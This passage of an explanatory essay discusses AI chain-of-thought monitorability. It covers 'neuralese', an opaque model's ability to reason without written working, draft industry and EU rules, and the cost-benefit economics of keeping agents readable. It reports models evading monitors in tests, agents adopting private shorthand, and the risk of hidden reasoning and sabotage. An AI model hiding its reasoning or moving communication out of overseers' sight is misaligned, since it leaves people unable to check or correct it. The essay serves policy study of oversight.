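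The institute returned to the subject in December. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026), Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong school student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, estimates the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its earlier median forecast was that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

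These results make Pachocki's factor of two less reassuring. The Astra essay cites experiments suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the task length by about six. The experiments had known flaws, and loops probably add less than new layers do, but a modest increase in depth could still matter.

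They don't show that loops caused the decline, which would take a comparison between Astra and a similar model without loops. Pachocki gives other reasons for the decline besides the mixing of reasoning with messages. Models have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and better initial training has made them more capable without any written reasoning. If these are the main causes, banning loops would not be enough to preserve monitoring.

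The institute still considers monitoring highly useful, but it found that Astra's reasoning sometimes becomes oddly worded, abbreviated text with missing spaces, probably as a side effect of training. Anthropic is developing tools to read internal states directly, but said in December that the tools were "not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense". This fits the poor results of the translators described earlier.

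### Microsoft's draft code and the European code of practice

Most proposals about monitoring concern a model's reasoning, but Microsoft's draft rules also cover messages. On 14 September 2026, the company published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft will guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

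According to Scribner's *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (2026), the code also prohibits them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. On 8 December, almost three months after the consultation opened, Scribner still described the code as a draft.

The part about communication is easier to apply than the part about reasoning. An engineer can check whether a channel between two models carries text or internal numbers. But every language model does some of its reasoning in internal numbers before each token, so a ban on reasoning in neuralese has to specify how much is allowed, which brings back the difficulties with depth. A ban on internal numbers also wouldn't stop agents from writing "@D8fB", which is text. A rule against hidden reasoning might cover such a code if agents adopted it to conceal something, but the GlossoGen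 agents adopted theirs only to save time.

On the day Scribner's article appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that AI agents were beginning to communicate in neuralese. Smith didn't identify the agents or say how common this was. Scribner notes that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments. The evidence from outside the laboratory concerns unusual words and shorthand.

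Europe has gone further towards requiring developers to report how well people can monitor their models. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report this, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice has them file the results with the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The 2025 text mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure.

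A duty to report doesn't oblige a company to keep its models readable. A developer could tell the AI Office that its new model is harder to monitor and still release it if it judged other safeguards to be enough. A report on how one model reasons might also not cover how several copies of it exchange information, which is why Redwood Research asks for both.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

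Experiments or disclosure could settle many of these disputes. Researchers could compare latent messages with text from agents trained to be brief. OpenAI could say whether Astra's loops can be adjusted, and Microsoft could say which agents Smith meant.

OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in a simulation, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't by itself establish that Astra is safer as well as harder to monitor, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If a monitor caught 80 percent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 percent of the next one's, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI saw evasion mainly in tests that told the model to evade, so detection seems unlikely to fall that much in ordinary use. Even so, a low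 flag count is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor.

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to deploy. Suppose keeping a team of agents readable costs an extra $2 million a year and raises the chance of catching a serious sabotage attempt from 60 to 90 percent. If such an attempt happens once in ten years, readability prevents 0.03 incidents a year (0.1 × 0.3), at about $67 million each. That is well worth paying if an incident does $1 billion of damage, but not if it does $10 million.

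The two sides often have very different disasters in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has estimated that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this was "not really a helpful frame". Both want more caution, but only someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would give up almost anything for a small improvement in monitoring.

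Researchers also disagree about whether to judge trade-offs case by case at all. Some think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because each small step makes the next one easier to defend. Hashim describes this view as treating any such step as "crossing the Rubicon". This view explains why a factor of two in depth didn't satisfy OpenAI's critics. A strict rule is simple to check and hard to erode, but it would forbid changes that make a model slightly harder to read and much safer in other ways.

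Redwood Research leaves the decision to companies but wants them to publish how they will weigh performance against monitorability, so that outsiders can argue with the policy before the models exist. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak also accepts that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but recommends developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and release, two steps that seem to have no serious drawbacks.

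### Whether one developer can bear the cost alone

A company that keeps its agents readable pays the whole cost, but other people share the benefit. Let g be what the company would gain from switching to an opaque code, p the added chance of a serious accident, H the total harm and s the share of the harm that falls on the company. The company profits from switching if

g > s p H,

while society as a whole gains only if g > pH. Suppose switching would earn $5 million and add a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the switch is a bad one for society. If the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss is $2 million, and it comes out $3 million ahead.

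Competition makes restraint harder, because a cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), Smith says of AI safety in general that a company falls behind if it delays a product to check its safety while its rivals do not, and asks the US Congress to pass common standards by the middle of 2027. Pachocki also wants safety requirements that apply to every developer, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

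For messages between agents, however, a company may often be able to bear the disadvantage of using text when others do not. Text helps its engineers find faults more quickly, lets customers inspect what they are paying for, and allows its agents to work with other companies' models. As long as most agents communicate in text, a company that stops using it with outside agents loses potential partners. Companies can also reduce the disadvantage by using shorter messages and documented formats.

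These advantages are weaker inside a single company's system, where every agent can run the same model and no outsider needs to join. They are weaker still for a model's private reasoning, because a more efficient design can improve everything the model does. According to one estimate in the debate over Astra, running a block of layers twice could help as much as adding about 38 percent more parameters. A company that refused this advantage while its rivals accepted it would need a larger, more expensive model to keep up.

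Cooperation has its own obstacles. Suleyman wants the leading laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but told Herrera that they would first have to agree on who the neutral evaluator would be, what it would do and when it would start. AI executives have also suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking US antitrust law. Companies would give up less by agreeing to disclose how their agents communicate than by agreeing to slow down, since each could still choose its own design. Disclosure would also let customers and regulators see which companies had stopped using text before the others felt obliged to follow.
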